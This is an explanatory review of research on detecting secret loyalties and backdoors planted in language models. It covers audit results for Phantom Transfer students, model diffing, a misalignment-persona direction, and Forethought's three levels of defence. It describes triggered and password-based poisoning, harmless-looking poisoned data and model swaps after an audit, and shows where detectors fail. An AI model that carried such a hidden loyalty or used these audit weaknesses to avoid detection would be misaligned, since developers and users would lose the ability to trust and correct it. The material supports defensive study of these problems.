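Draganov and colleagues included a clean model when they audited their Phantom Transfer students. They asked each model four questions, about its loyalty, its favourite thing, what it should remember to mention, and what it should leave out. GPT-5 then judged whether the answers were suspicious. The table shows how often it judged that they were.

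| Model | Plain liking for Reagan | Liking for Catholicism triggered by Reagan |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

Direct questions therefore worked well for detecting the plain version but badly for three of the four triggered models. This is expected, because none of the four questions mentioned Reagan and the test measured only the default rate, T(M, C₀).

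Even for the plain version, GPT-5's verdicts gave little information about the cause of the alarm. It recognised that somebody had steered the model's opinions in 0% to 60% of verdicts, depending on which of the four students it was judging. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of verdicts on GPT-4.1, 30% on Gemma and none on the other two. For the triggered models, it never identified a backdoor from the direct questions and never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, even for the Gemma model that it flagged 80% of the time.

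A 30% false-alarm rate would also be a nuisance in practice. If one model in 100 were poisoned, the test would flag it along with about 30 clean ones. The rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten verdicts for each, and the clean Gemma's rate differed between the two experiments. Neither experiment tested a clean GPT-4.1 or OLMo, so it is unclear how often the test would have flagged clean versions of those models.

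Other audits of the same students did worse. Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model, scored the plain pro-Reagan students 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, but it scored the clean Gemma 6.4. A test that had the models complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to" flagged the plain Gemma student 60% of the time and the plain OLMo student 100%, against 40% for the clean model.

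Questioning the plain Phantom Transfer models revealed signs of a problem after data filters had failed. But in tests of models with narrow secret loyalties, questioning from outside worked poorly, and monitoring the training data was more useful.

### Comparing the model before and after training

A developer who has a model's weights can examine its internals as well as question it. The early probes for sleeper agents examined a single model and needed a prompt containing the trigger. A developer who fine-tunes a trusted model also has the version from before fine-tuning, and can compare the two to look for what changed.

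Szablewski and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, which Minder and colleagues developed. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations on text x, and h₁(x) those of the fine-tuned model. The average change over many texts is

δ = average of [h₁(x) − h₀(x)].

The tester then adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions. If fine-tuning shifted the model slightly towards some subject on all text, amplifying that shift may make the model talk about the subject. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, because the method relies on a small effect of the training that is present even on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues found that this often revealed what a narrowly trained model had learned, but worked less well when the training data also contained unrelated material.

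Szablewski and colleagues suspected that the usual test models make such methods look better than they are. They gave two models with about a billion parameters three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. Each quirk had a topic as its trigger and appeared elsewhere at an average rate of only 0.14%. The researchers planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. They trained 61 models in all, then used them as teachers for 96 student models built on a different base model.

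The researchers used amplified differences and three other methods to examine the models. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The other two translated the activation differences directly into likely words. Success varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the base model, even though the behaviour was equally strong. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's normal post-training data than when they had added a separate round of training. Quirks were generally much harder to find in the student models, which had learned from transcripts written by another model.

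Both of the harder cases resemble realistic poisoning. An insider who alters part of a developer's post-training data would be mixing the quirk into normal training, and a supplier of model-written data would be passing it from a teacher model to a student model. The results show that good scores on standard test models are unreliable. However, the models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, so the results don't show that the methods would fail on a large one.

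The AuditBench results support the same conclusion. Tools that examined the model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points when the training against confession was stronger. Sometimes the tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, when a sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles.

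### The misalignment direction as a detector

An alternative to searching for any change is to check for movement in a direction already known to be bad. Earlier work had found internal features and directions linked to a misaligned persona. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied such a direction in Qwen2.5-32B after training on the insecure-code data. They computed it as

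P = average activations on misaligned answers − average activations on aligned answers.

They then measured how closely the change caused by fine-tuning, Δ, pointed along P, using the cosine of the angle between the two.

The direction affects behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%.

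The direction separates misaligned from aligned answers fairly well. Even in the base model, before any fine-tuning, its AUROC was about 0.89, and repeated runs gave 0.84 to 0.93. But these figures measure how well it sorts individual answers, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the method would flag a clean model or pass a poisoned one.

Comparing whole models gave less clear results. On the answers used to build P, training a LoRA adapter on insecure code moved the instruction-tuned model towards misalignment, with a cosine of +0.11, while secure code barely moved it. But on a separate set of texts, the cosine was negative for every version of that model, including the misaligned ones. Models trained on insecure code still scored higher than those trained on secure code, so a developer with a matched clean model could have ranked them, but one who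 treated only positive values as a warning would have missed the misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt also found that training an adapter on insecure code concentrated the weight changes along P at 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. They then built a second misalignment direction without using any data from the misaligned models, which is closer to what a defender could prepare in advance. Adding this direction to a model caused misalignment, but the concentration of weight changes along it no longer distinguished harmful training from harmless training, with scores for both ranging from 1.04 to 1.49 times chance.

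This is a serious limitation for finding a hidden disposition. Computing P requires misaligned answers, and one of Drake and Eberstadt's training runs produced too few. A model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger would produce almost none. Directions taken from different kinds of harmful data also overlapped little. After correcting for patterns common to all activations, the similarity was 0.27 between insecure code and medical advice, and 0.12 or less for the other pairs. A model loyal to a politician might not shift along any of these directions, since it could remain polite, honest and helpful on every subject that didn't concern the politician.

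A developer also cannot safely suppress the direction as a precaution. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the 32-billion-parameter model away from it during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from about 24% to 50%. Pushing in random directions caused no increase. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push by moving the model further towards the misaligned persona, which left it more misaligned once the push was removed.

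### Three levels of defence

No test of the finished model is reliable enough to use alone, so it is also important to know where the model and its data came from. Forethought distinguishes three situations, Plans A, B and C, by how much auditors can assume given the company's security.

| | Tamper-proof record of training data | Audit of the trained model | Assurance that the audited model is the one in use |
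|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

Forethought considers three kinds of attack: a loyalty that operates all the time, a loyalty that needs a password, and a password that only removes the model's safeguards. An insider might use the third to get a model's help in planting a loyalty in its successor. Forethought regards it as less worrying in itself but easier to carry out and perhaps much harder to stop.

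Under Plan A, an attacker can't add unrecorded data, and auditors can filter the recorded data before training or search it afterwards for the source of a suspicious behaviour. This should catch crude poison, such as examples that openly demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants. It would be less effective against data like the Phantom Transfer answers, which would look harmless in the record. Forethought similarly anticipates that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might use it to design innocuous-looking data. The company should therefore be extra cautious with anything generated midway through training unless it has tracked and vetted the source. If an attacker could practise against the company's filters, the company might also have to keep the details of those filters secret from most of its staff.

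Under Plan B, auditors can examine only the model. They have a reasonable chance of catching a loyalty that operates all the time, if they think to test for the right principal. A loyalty triggered by a password is much harder to find. Forethought wrote in January 2026 that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models available at the time by questioning them, but the tests of narrow loyalties since then suggest that this was optimistic. Forethought expects Plan B to eventually be insufficient and recommends it only as a stopgap.

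Forethought suggests experiments that might strengthen this defence. Defenders could plant several passwords of their own and train the model to ignore them, hoping it learns to ignore the attacker's too. This may not work, because training the sleeper agents to ignore fake triggers left their response to the real one intact. Defenders could instead plant a master password that overrides all others and include it in every prompt once the model is deployed. They could also compare the model during use with a smaller copy trained only on its ordinary behaviour. If their outputs suddenly diverged, the password might be present. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods works against an unknown password.

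Under Plan C, an audit can find flaws in the model that the auditors received, but an attacker can replace that model afterwards. The replacement might have different weights, or the same weights with a different system prompt, in which case the attacker needs no poisoned data. Better auditing cannot solve this, because the auditors never see the model that people use. The remedy is to use ordinary security to control who can change a deployed model or its prompt. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that the leading AI companies were still vulnerable to such a replacement.
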